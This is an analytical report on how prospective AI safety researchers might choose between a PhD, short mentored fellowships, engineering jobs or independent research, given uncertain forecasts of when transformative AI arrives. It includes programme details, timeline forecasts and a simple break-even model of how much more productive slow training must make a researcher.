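# Slow and Fast Training for AI Safety Researchers When AI Timelines Are Uncertain

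## What are the routes into AI safety research, and how long does each take?

A student who finishes a computer science degree in December 2026 and wants to do AI safety research has two main ways to train. She can apply this winter for a PhD that starts in autumn 2027 and, in the United States, will probably run into 2033. Or she can apply for a fellowship of a few months, with a stipend and an experienced mentor, and be looking for a research job before a PhD student has finished the first year. Which is better depends a good deal on when transformative AI arrives, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of science. Nobody knows when that will be, and people's timelines, the field's word for their probability distributions over the date, differ a lot.

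AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. Much of it consists of experiments on language models. Alignment researchers try to make a system's aims match what its developers and users intend. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. AI control researchers design safeguards meant to hold even if a model is working against its operators. Others measure dangerous abilities or work on policy. The employers are the companies that build the models (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind), independent organisations such as Redwood Research and METR, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and universities. Former fellows of one Berkeley programme now work at every non-university employer named here, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*.

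The field is small. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put it at roughly 600 full-time technical researchers, plus 500 people in non-technical work such as governance. In early 2024, MATS, the largest fellowship programme, used a figure of about 500 technical researchers. Both numbers are rough because they depend on whether to count people such as PhD students and engineers who spend half the week on safety. The 2025 figure is probably too low by now, since Anthropic alone has taken more than 200 people through its fellowship since early 2025, though not all of them were new to the field or stayed in it. For comparison, American universities awarded 1,772 doctorates in computer science in the 2023–24 academic year.

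### Who does what in a research team

Research jobs differ mainly in who picks the questions. A research contributor works on an agenda someone else has set, writing the code, running the experiments and working out why results look odd. A research lead generates and selects the ideas, sets the agenda and can supervise others. A senior researcher is a research lead with a track record. In a small organisation, one person may work as both contributor and lead in the same week.

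Beyond technical skill, a lead most needs research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. MATS selects people for taste, depth (command of a specialist field), and breadth (knowledge of other research areas). Its definition of taste covers which hypotheses to consider, which assumptions to test, how to measure progress, and when to drop a line of research.

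Research managers support projects but don't set the agenda, and they mostly don't run experiments. At MATS, they track each fellow's progress, help when a project gets stuck, and assist with grant applications and deadlines. After the winter 2023–24 programme, the median fellow and the median mentor each reported getting about 10% more done because of them. These self-reports have no comparison group, but they give some idea of how much research managers help.

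MATS staff also sort researchers by what they are good at. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), which drew on interviews with people across the field, they described three types:

- An iterator is a strong experimentalist who runs quick cycles of testing and revision within an existing line of work.
- A connector links theory to experiment and can open up a new line of work.
- An amplifier knows enough to be useful as a researcher but contributes most by managing people and projects, or by communicating.

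These types don't exactly match the job titles. An iterator may be a first-year contributor or lead a large empirical team. A connector is more or less a future lead, while many amplifiers become research managers.

### The PhD

Slow training takes about three to seven years to prepare someone for full independent work, and the standard route is a PhD. In the United States, the graduate in the example has to apply soon because many computer science departments close applications in the first half of December. She sends transcripts, a statement of purpose and letters of reference, hears back in late winter or spring, and starts in August or September. She spends the first year or two on coursework and early research, then takes a qualifying exam, proposes a thesis, and writes a series of papers and a dissertation. One professor, her adviser, supervises her throughout. Her freedom to choose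 a topic depends on the adviser and on whose grant pays for the work.

For how long all this takes, the best American source is the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*, which covers everyone who received such a degree in 2023–24. It has three different clocks for computer science:

| Counting from | Median years to the doctorate |
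|---|---|
| Start of the doctoral programme | 5.7 |
| Start of graduate school | 6.8 |
| Bachelor's degree | 8.0 |

The times differ because 70% of these people had also earned a master's degree, and some had spent time in jobs. The first row applies to someone who goes almost straight from a bachelor's degree into a doctoral programme. If she started in September 2027, she would finish around May 2033 at the median. The median age of new doctorate recipients in the data was 30.4. These figures come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Survey of Earned Doctorates*, which covers only people who received the degree, so it leaves out people who quit after, say, four years. A typical member of this group began around 2018 and worked through the pandemic, which may have added some months.

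British doctorates are shorter than American ones and include little or no coursework. The University of Hull, for example, expects full-time computer science students to submit their thesis within three years and three months. A student who started in October 2027 would submit by January 2031 and take the oral examination after that. Universities in much of continental Europe ask for a master's degree first, and the doctorate then takes three to five years, so the total time after a bachelor's degree is closer to the American total.

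The pay is modest. Nearly nine in ten of the American computer science graduates had received tuition remission, and stipends range from under $30,000 to over $50,000 a year depending on the university. In Britain the main public funder, UKRI, sets a minimum stipend of £21,805 for 2026–27, according to its *Guidance for training grant holders*. UKRI now aims to keep that minimum at or above the take-home pay from a job at the national living wage. But it funded only 17% of new doctoral students in 2024–25, and the rest relied on universities, charities, employers or their own money.

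A new PhD graduate can go directly to a company or a safety organisation as a research scientist, or take a postdoctoral post of a year or more, which is the usual step towards a professorship but pays less than industry.

### The fast-track fellowship

A fast-track fellowship is a funded, mentored research programme of roughly three to twelve months that leads directly to jobs. MATS (now short for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) reports that it has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021, with more than 100 mentors.

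The December graduate has missed the winter MATS cohort, which closed to applicants on 6 September. Applications for the summer cohort open on 17 December, and the program runs from 1 June to 20 August 2027. The application process will probably resemble the winter one, in which applicants choose among seven tracks, from empirical research to biosecurity, and begin with written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who pass this stage on the empirical track then take one or two assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours. Next they apply to streams, which are research agendas led by one or more mentors. Mentors interview the applicants they like, both sides rank each other, and a matching process produces a single offer.

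According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the main programme is 12 weeks of full-time work in Berkeley or London and pays fellows $1,600 a week, or $19,200 total. MATS also covers travel, housing, and weekday lunches and dinners, and gives each fellow $24,000 of computing. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and write to them between meetings. Most also meet a research manager weekly. All fellows submit a research plan about halfway through and present their results at a symposium in the last days. Fellows develop their research direction with their mentor and, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, become more independent as the programme goes on.

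The extension matters because twelve weeks is short for a research project. Fellows with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can apply for another 6 or 12 months, with a monthly stipend, housing and computing. About 80% of applicants get it. The extension usually begins about two weeks after the main programme ends, so a summer 2027 fellow who takes it would finish between March and September 2028. They would then look for a job, found an organisation or start a doctorate.

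The other programmes vary the same pattern:

- Astra, at the Constellation research centre in Berkeley, lasts about five months and pays $8,400 a month. Host organisations pitch projects to the fellows, who meet a mentor and a research manager every week, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*. The current cohort runs until February 2027.
- The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months. Anthropic's researchers propose projects, and fellows choose one and shape it with them. Anthropic paid $3,850 a week in its mid-2026 cohorts and did not sponsor visas. The deadline for the January 2027 cohort was 18 October, but applications are rolling. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a university careers notice, recommended that cohort especially to students graduating in December.
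- Pivotal is shorter, at nine weeks in London, with a cohort of about 25. Pivotal paid £6,000, or £8,000 to senior fellows, in summer 2026, and offers strong projects up to six more months.
- SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote. It takes 5 to 20 hours a week for three months, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, and people can fit it around a degree or a job. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. It works better as a first taste of research than as a bridge into employment.

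None of these requires a PhD, though 28% of the 63 people in MATS's winter 2023–24 programme had one or were studying for one. People can also take one route soon after another. For example, a fellowship that ends on 20 August leaves just enough time to start a PhD that autumn.

### Direct hiring as an engineer

Some people skip the training programmes and apply directly for jobs. Safety teams need engineers to build the software that experiments run on, and a strong programmer can be useful there before knowing much about safety. For full-time roles, Anthropic asks for a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience, and it sponsors visas. It asks for more years of experience for more senior posts, so this route is easier for someone with a few years in software than for a new graduate.

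The engineering route has no fixed length. Hiring takes weeks or months, and the engineer contributes to research from the first day, supervised by an ordinary manager. The large AI companies advertise salaries of several hundred thousand dollars a year for research engineers, far above any stipend mentioned so far. Small non-profits generally pay less than these companies. Someone who can program but lacks the machine learning skills can prepare at ARENA, a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London, which Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, describes as preparation for the research programmes. ARENA covers travel and accommodation, and anyone can work through its curriculum at home for free. Depending on the employer, an engineer may stay an engineer, or start proposing experiments and gradually become a lead.

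### Independent research

The last route is to pick a question and work on it without an employer, on savings or a grant. A researcher who wants a grant sends a proposal to a philanthropic funder, often for six months or a year of support, then publishes the results and uses them to get the next grant or a job. No one supervises the work unless the researcher finds a mentor. This route is a common fallback. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would most likely have done without the programme, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, and another 13% said the same but with a mentor.

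The MATS Residency is a new salaried version for people who already have their own research agenda. Larkin reports that it lasts 6 to 24 months and pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year, and that residents have outside advisers instead of a mentor who sets the project. MATS accepts up to 30 residents a year in three intakes, and the next application window opens in March 2027. New graduates can apply, since MATS says it judges applicants on their work, not their CVs, but few people finish a first degree with a research agenda that could fill two years.

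### Early and late pivots

People choosing among these routes can overestimate or underestimate how much time they have. In an early pivot, someone leaves slow training for a fast route, and transformative AI arrives later than they expected. For example, a graduate might start a PhD in 2027, leave for a fellowship in 2029 because she is convinced that transformative AI is two years away, and then see it arrive in 2045. In a late pivot, someone stays in slow training until too little time remains. If the same graduate stayed in her PhD until 2033 and transformative AI arrived in 2031, she would spend the critical period, the months or years around its arrival when people expect safety work to matter most, partway through her thesis.

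Funders, universities and programme managers make this choice for the field as a whole. They pivot too early if they move money from doctoral scholarships into short fellowships and transformative AI then takes decades. They pivot too late if they keep funding mainly doctorates until newcomers no longer have time to become useful, or to become senior. A newcomer can become a useful contributor within months but needs years longer to build a senior researcher's track record, so the field may still have time to train contributors when it is too late to train new leads.

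Both terms depend on when transformative AI arrives, which is known only in hindsight. The graduate who left in 2029 had to choose without knowing that date, so she may have read the evidence correctly and still have pivoted early.

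## How likely is slow training to finish before transformative AI arrives?

A student who starts an American PhD in September 2027 will finish around May 2033 at the median pace, or in mid-2032 if she is a bit faster. If she starts a six-month fellowship in June 2027 instead, she will finish around the end of that year. So she needs to know how likely transformative AI is to arrive by the end of 2027, and by 2032 or 2033. Several forecasters have published enough numbers to estimate this roughly. Based on their numbers, the chance that transformative AI arrives before she finishes the PhD ranges from under 20% to over 80%.

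Some of that spread is plain disagreement. The rest comes from people forecasting different events under similar names.

### What exactly is supposed to arrive

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses several milestones. Two of the definitions here come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the one for SAR comes from a later update in November:

- Automated Coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
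- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The philosopher Toby Ord focuses more on AI's effects. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), he forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. This is close to what transformative AI has meant so far in this report. A company could have a SAR on its own servers well before anyone else notices a change in the pace of science.

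The milestone a forecast predicts matters to someone choosing a career, because human safety work could stop mattering at different points. Once a company has SARs, it can also give them its safety experiments, which may leave little work for people who run experiments. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) separates that moment from the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and from effects in the physical world. If the point of no return comes early, a student could be too late to help even while her university is still running normally, but if it comes late, people could do useful safety work for years after AI has overtaken the experts.

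Nobody knows how long the gaps are. Mowshowitz expects a SAR to lead quickly to something like TED-AI, because the company can use it to build better AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with long timelines usually dispute this step. They think AI could automate AI research and then get stuck, for example because data in other fields is hard to collect. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project represented his own uncertainty about the gap in the simulations behind the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). For each run, he randomly chose whether to cap the time from Automated Coder to TED-AI at two years, five years, ten years or not at all. In a quarter of the runs, he also set a minimum of six months.

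A small gap between AI's abilities and their visible effects has already appeared. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI had beaten most forecasts of its abilities over 18 months. Most forecasters had not expected large effects on GDP and employment so soon, and those effects had not come.

### The forecasts and how they have moved

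The best-known early forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose 2027 as the single most likely year, but their medians were later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and the others' ran into the early 2030s.

The forecasts then moved later. Eli Lifland, another author, moved his median for TED-AI from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 by that November. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By April, the forecasts were moving earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mostly because AI had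 improved at coding faster than they had expected. The August update moved the dates slightly earlier still.

The forecasts shifted much more in the November update. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a SAR will likely arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected a SAR soonest, had given even odds of one before 2029. Halstead had given only a 60% chance that the Automated Coder, a less demanding milestone, would arrive by January 2030. A report by the evaluation group METR changed their minds most. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

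These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The group's different methods for estimating when a SAR will arrive give medians ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

Others also shortened their timelines, though not always by as much. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would find it surprising but not shocking if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

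Ord is far less sure of any date. In March 2026, his median was 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years away and about a 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, he kept the 2038 median but wouldn't rule out arrival within nine months.

Panels of forecasters tend to give later dates than the AI Futures Project. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel in what year more than half the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and the experts' median answer was 2050 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). The panel's definition of AGI, as given in Lee's (2026) Korean blog post comparing such forecasts, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, is AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the human cost. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the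 METR report. Aggregate forecasts can also change quickly. Ord reproduces a chart in which the average forecast of the time until AGI on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years.

### The odds for a PhD and for a fellowship

The chance that each milestone arrives before the training ends is as follows. Italics mark interpolations or other estimates from the published numbers.

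| Forecast | Milestone | By end of 2027 (fellowship) | By June 2032 (quicker PhD) | By May 2033 (median PhD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR, if no slowdown | Likely | *Likely* | *Likely* |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI, if no slowdown | 35–65% | *69–83%* | *74–86%* |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | *Under 50%* | *Over 50%* | *Over 50%* |
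| Kokotajlo, as of March 2026 | TED-AI | *18%* | *58%* | *64%* |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | *6%* | *25%* | *29%* |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI | *4%* | *16%* | *18%* |

Applying Kokotajlo's old forecast to the PhD takes the least guesswork. Ord broke the forecast down by American presidential term, giving 28% for the current term, 35% for the next and 13% for the one after. The first two add up to 63% by January 2033, and a few more months bring the total to about 64%.

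The known points in Ord's own forecast are 10% by March 2029, 20% by March 2031 and 50% by 2038. Straight lines between them give 25% by June 2032 and 29% by May 2033. The real curve surely bends, but probably not enough to matter here.

The November range for TED-AI stops at the end of 2027, so the PhD figures need an assumption about later years. In March, Kokotajlo gave a 72% chance that TED-AI would come after January 2029, and about half of that 72% fell within the four years after that date. If the chance that TED-AI has not arrived by the end of 2027 shrinks at the same rate, it falls by about 59.4% by the end of May 2033. A 35% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 then becomes 35 + 0.594 × 65, or about 74%, by the end of May 2033. A 65% chance becomes about 86%.

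The LEAP row is the least reliable because it is based only on a median. It assumes the same chance of arrival every year from mid-2026, set so that the probability reaches 50% by 2050. The experts named a year assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, so the figures would be a little lower without that assumption. The Sentinel row treats its date as a median, which puts half the probability on each side of 2028 but gives little information about other years.

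If the student thinks there is a one in four chance that companies or governments will slow AI enough to push TED-AI past 2033, the 74–86% in the November row falls to about 55–65%, which is still more likely than not.

The fellowship looks much safer in every row, but it still isn't safe on the November forecast. If a SAR arrives in 2027, she could still be writing up her project. Mowshowitz also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months at the current pace. Anyone who believes that would have to worry that even a fellowship starting in June might be too slow.

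Finishing before the milestone is only the minimum. A student who graduates a month before it has almost no time to use what she learned, so the calculation also has to include how much better a researcher the PhD makes her.

### Why the median is a poor guide

A student whose PhD ends in 2033 could finish before transformative AI arrives, even if the median forecast is 2030. In March, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was 2030, but he gave a 37% chance that it would come after January 2033 and about a 24% chance that it would come in January 2037 or later.

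Relying on the median can also make slow training look safer than it is. Ord's median is 2038, five years after a 2033 graduate would finish, but on his numbers there is about a 29% chance that transformative AI arrives before she graduates. Someone with the same median who was certain it would arrive between 2036 and 2040 would put that chance at zero, and could easily make a different decision.

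These distributions are skewed because transformative AI can't arrive earlier than now but could arrive very late. Most of the probability is in the near years, and the rest declines slowly. Half of Ord's probability falls in the 12 years to 2038, the next 40% is spread over most of a century, and the last 10% comes after that. Even the most likely year can have a low probability. Kokotajlo's distribution peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of TED-AI by then.

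Ord thinks this also explains some of the public arguments about timelines. One person warns that the world could change completely within three years, and another answers that it will more likely take 10 to 20. Both are right on Ord's own distribution. The student needs a forecaster's probability that transformative AI will arrive by the date she would finish her training.

### Should the distribution be broad?

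Ord argues that people should respond to lasting disagreement among experts by adopting a broad distribution over arrival dates. When he wrote his essay, expert views ranged from that of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030, to that of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median for fully automating remote work was 2045. These are informed people who have looked at much of the same evidence. Anyone who holds a narrow range of dates must think it very unlikely that those who disagree have better judgment on the question. Ord thinks that among equals, the other side should have the better judgment about half the time.

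Ord adds that the experts are mostly unsure. Kokotajlo's 80% interval in March ran from 2027 to after 2050. In a set of leading estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. Ord suggests that combining several experts' distributions is a reasonable approach.

One way to combine the forecasts is to average them, though this is crude because their milestones differ. The November update gives 80% for TED-AI by May 2033 (roughly the middle of its range), Ord gives 29%, and the LEAP experts give 18%. The average is 42% with equal weights, or 52% if the November update gets half the weight and the others a quarter each. The student therefore has to decide how much more to trust the people who have just changed their minds. One commenter on Ord's *Broad Timelines* found that deferring to others made their distribution a bit wider and the median longer,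 but also raised the chance they gave to very short timelines.

The best reply to Ord is that the experts now have track records, and some have been more accurate than others. Todd found that superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Todd says he underestimated it too. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open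 problems. Given these errors, it seems hard to give the LEAP median of 2050 the same weight as forecasts from people who came closer.

It is less clear how much the METR report should reduce this uncertainty. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for judging its main conclusions, so outsiders can check that scores rose faster much better than they can check why. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic also gave its researchers far more computing power for experiments, in which case AI would account for less of the speed-up. He also argues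 that the report contains no evidence about the step from a SAR to TED-AI, so someone who expected progress to stall there has no reason to change their mind.

That last objection seems right. The new evidence is a good reason to expect automated AI research early, quite possibly before the student finishes her first year. It is a weaker reason to move Ord's date, which also depends on how well AI does outside AI research and how fast the world responds.

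In August, even the AI Futures Project's fastest model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November, which the group now infers from METR's report. This is evidence for earlier dates, but it also suggests that the August distributions were too narrow. Before this, the group had already changed its forecasts twice: in 2025 it moved them later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. A student who would finish her degree in 2033 could reasonably put the chance that TED-AI arrives first at a little over half, and not be very surprised if she revised that by 20 percentage points before her first term.

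## How much better must slow training be to justify its length?

A student who chooses a PhD over a fellowship gives up four or five years of work she could have done after the fellowship, in the hope of becoming a better researcher. How much better she has to be depends on how soon transformative AI is likely to arrive. If there is an even chance that it arrives within ten years, she needs to come out about 1.4 times as productive as a fellowship would have made her. If there is an even chance within eighteen months, she needs to be 8 times as productive. These figures come from a very simple model and depend heavily on some of its assumptions.

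### Why people train first and work later

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) gives the main reasons to do some kinds of work early and others late. The reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing distant problems clearly. Someone who spends ten years making one type of AI safer may find that another problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

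Other effects favour an early start. A change of direction does more good the sooner it comes. A lasting improvement in someone's abilities is useful for longer if she makes it young; Ord's example is a university degree. People who join a field early can recruit others. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so adding many people later can't fully make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this last effect, which he calls serial depth, because the business examples he knew covered at most a couple of years.

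Ord thought it quite plausible that research on a specific risk in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. So he advised people to put more of the next decade into training, recruitment and strategy. But he relied on a survey in which the median expert expected an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, then about 25 years away. That decade is over, and Ord's median for transformative AI is now 2038, so his reasoning supports direct research more than it did in 2014.

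Economists have a standard model of the same trade-off. In Ben-Porath (1967), in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*, people divide their time between earning money and building human capital, which here means the skills, judgement, reputation and contacts that raise a person's later output. With *n* years left before retirement, one more unit of human capital is worth

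*a* / (*r* + *δ*) × [1 − exp(−(*r* + *δ*)*n*)]

where *a* is what the unit earns in a year, *r* is the interest rate and *δ* is the rate at which skills decay. If *r* and *δ* add up to 10%, a new skill is worth 98% of its maximum to someone with 40 years left, 63% with ten years, 39% with five and 18% with two. People therefore train full-time when they are young, then train less and less, and stop when they retire.

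There is some evidence that people behave like this. *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) compares people who started with the same risk of Huntington disease, an inherited disorder that shortens life. Those who turned out to have the mutation completed less education and job training. The estimates imply that a 10% shorter life expectancy lowers college attendance by about 10%.

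Ben-Porath assumed that people know when they will retire. The student doesn't know when transformative AI will arrive, so she needs a version of the calculation with an uncertain end date.

### The break-even ratio

The simplest forecast is that, as long as transformative AI hasn't arrived, it is always equally likely to arrive in the next year. Call the yearly rate *h*. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after *t* years is then exp(−*ht*). Suppose someone trains for *d* years and then does *q* units of useful research a year until transformative AI makes her work irrelevant. Adding up *q* × exp(−*ht*) over all the years after *d* gives her expected output:

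*q* × exp(−*hd*) / *h*

Here exp(−*hd*) is the chance that she finishes training in time, and 1/*h* is the average number of years she then has left.

The break-even ratio is how many times more productive slow training must make a person to equal the expected output of the fast route. Setting the two routes equal, the 1/*h* cancels and the ratio is exp(*h* × extra years). Since *h* is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the median time to arrival, this simplifies to:

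break-even ratio = 2^(extra years / median)

To justify its length, the PhD has to double the researcher's productivity if the extra training takes as long as the median AI timeline, and quadruple it if the extra training takes twice as long.

Compared with the fellowship, a fairly quick PhD takes the student 4.5 extra years, and a PhD at the median pace about 5.4.

| Median time to arrival | Break-even ratio, 4.5 extra years | Break-even ratio, 5.4 extra years |
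|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 years | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 3 years | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 years | 8 | 12 |

The chance that transformative AI arrives before the fellowship ends doesn't affect the ratio, because both routes fail in that case. That chance might still be a reason to skip both and look for a job in January. So the AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 matters less to this choice than she might expect. She needs to know how quickly the remaining probability falls from 2028 on.

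She can get a rough answer from published forecasts by dividing the chance that transformative AI hasn't arrived when the fellowship ends by the chance that it hasn't arrived when the PhD ends. If the yearly rate is constant, this is exactly the ratio in the formula. For a PhD that ends in May 2033, Ord's forecast gives 94% divided by 71%, or about 1.3. The LEAP experts' median gives 1.2, and Kokotajlo's March forecast for TED-AI gives 2.3. The November update gives 2.5 if the years after 2027 follow the pattern of Kokotajlo's older forecast. That is probably too low for someone who agrees with the update, who would presumably put much of the remaining probability in 2028 and 2029.

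*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023) does the same division with an earlier forecast. Lawsen was then an adviser at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 9% chance that AGI by their definition had already arrived and a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029, about six years away. A six-year delay would therefore keep 41/91, or 45%, of a career's value, and would be worth it if it made the person a bit more than twice as effective. Lawsen thought a person's fit with a particular PhD could easily matter more than that.

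Tristan Cook objected in the comments that shorter timelines should still mean someone has to be a better fit. Benjamin Todd made a similar point. He thought that moving the median from 25 years to 20 would hardly matter, but that the probability of arrival within ten years could matter a lot.

The formula supports Todd. Shortening the median from 25 years to 20 raises the break-even ratio only from 1.13 to 1.17, while shortening the median from 5 years to 3 raises the ratio from 1.9 to 2.8. Lawsen's title was good advice for people with long timelines but is poor advice for someone who expects transformative AI in about three years.

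### How the spread of dates changes the answer

Real forecasts don't have a constant yearly rate, and two people who expect the same average date can have different break-even ratios. Suppose transformative AI will arrive in either 2 years or 20, with equal odds. The fellowship takes half a year and the PhD five. The fellow gets 1.5 productive years in the short case and 19.5 in the long one, an average of 10.5. The PhD student gets none in the short case and 15 in the long one, an average of 7.5. The break-even ratio is 10.5/7.5, or 1.4.

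If everyone knew that transformative AI was exactly 11 years away, which is the same average, the fellow would still get 10.5 productive years but the student would get only 6, so the ratio would rise to 1.75. Uncertainty helps the student because her productive years can't fall below zero. If transformative AI arrives three years before she graduates, that outcome counts as zero in her average rather than minus three.

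Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, wrote in his 2024 post *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that a ten-year timeframe would leave a PhD graduate around five years to work as a research lead. One commenter replied that this confuses transformative AI arriving *in* about ten years with it arriving *within* ten years. If there is an even chance of it arriving within ten years, it could come in nine years or in one, and depending on the distribution, it could be wrong to spend five years training first. Another commenter answered that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible world. Research quality varies enormously, so a PhD might plausibly triple it, and then doing research for half the time could be better.

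The first commenter is right about the confusion, but correcting it makes the PhD look better. If transformative AI comes in exactly ten years, a five-year PhD uses up half the student's time, so it has to double her productivity to break even. If its chance of arriving is instead the same each year, with a median of ten years, the PhD only has to multiply her productivity by about 1.4. She has a 71% chance of finishing before it arrives, and would then have more than 14 years left on average. A PhD that tripled her productivity would be worth it until the median fell to about three years, though this calculation doesn't show whether PhDs raise productivity that much.

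So far, a year of research in 2028 has counted as much as a year in the critical period. At the other extreme, suppose that only work in the last year before transformative AI arrives counts. If it arrives in 2 or 20 years, the fellow is doing research in that last year in both cases, but the student is only if it takes 20, so the break-even ratio rises from 1.4 to 2. If it is certain to arrive in 11 years, both are ready well in advance, so the ratio falls to 1 and any improvement would justify the PhD.

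Uncertainty about the date therefore helps slow training if every year counts equally, and hurts it if only the end counts. But with a constant yearly rate, it doesn't matter which years count, because someone who has just finished training faces the same future whenever they finish. Nearsightedness is a reason to give the last years more weight, while serial depth favors the earlier ones, since late research may depend on earlier results.

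### Useful work, learning and leaving

The formula gives no credit for work done during a PhD, which is clearly too harsh. Lawsen compares a PhD to an entry-level research job and points out that Collin Burns produced a notable paper as a second-year PhD student. If a student does half as much useful research as the fellow during the extra years, the gap between the break-even ratio and 1 halves. For 4.5 extra years, the ratio falls from 1.4 to 1.2 with a ten-year median, and from 8 to 4.5 with an eighteen-month median. This reduction applies only if the student can spend the PhD on AI safety.

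The fellow also learns on the job, so the PhD has to improve the student more to justify its length. Suppose the fellow's output grows by 10% a year until the student graduates, and both then stay at the same level. With a ten-year median, the student now has to graduate about twice as productive as the fellow was at the start, rather than the 1.4 times required if the fellow didn't improve. The fellow is 1.5 times as productive by then, so the student needs to be about 1.3 times as productive as the fellow at graduation. If the fellow keeps catching up afterwards, the PhD has to give the student a bigger advantage for the time that advantage lasts.

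Students can also leave a PhD early. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* makes this point to people who worry about being stuck for six years, but warns that dropping out may upset an adviser and make things harder for other safety-minded applicants. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* was written by someone who started a PhD and quit.

The value of being free to leave depends on how early the warning comes. In the example with 2 or 20 years, suppose the student learns after one year which case she is in. In the 2-year case, she leaves, does a six-month fellowship and works for the last six months. If all years count equally, the break-even ratio falls only from 1.40 to 1.37. If only the last year counts, it falls from 2 to 1.5.

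The fellow can change plans too, by starting a PhD later. Lawsen agrees that it is easier to drop out of a PhD than to drop into one, but points out that someone who learns that timelines are short because AGI has just arrived can't do anything about it, while someone who learns that they are long still has years to act. This asymmetry favours behaving as if timelines are short.

In the same example, a fellow could work until year 2, see that nothing has happened, and then start a five-year PhD. She would get 1.5 ordinary productive years in both cases, plus 13 years at the higher level in the long case. If every year counts equally, this plan beats an immediate PhD unless the PhD makes her more than 1.5 times as productive, and it beats never doing a PhD if the PhD makes her more than about 1.4 times as productive. Waiting is therefore the best of the three plans only in the narrow range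 between about 1.4 and 1.5, but someone who is unsure what a PhD would do for her could easily be in it.

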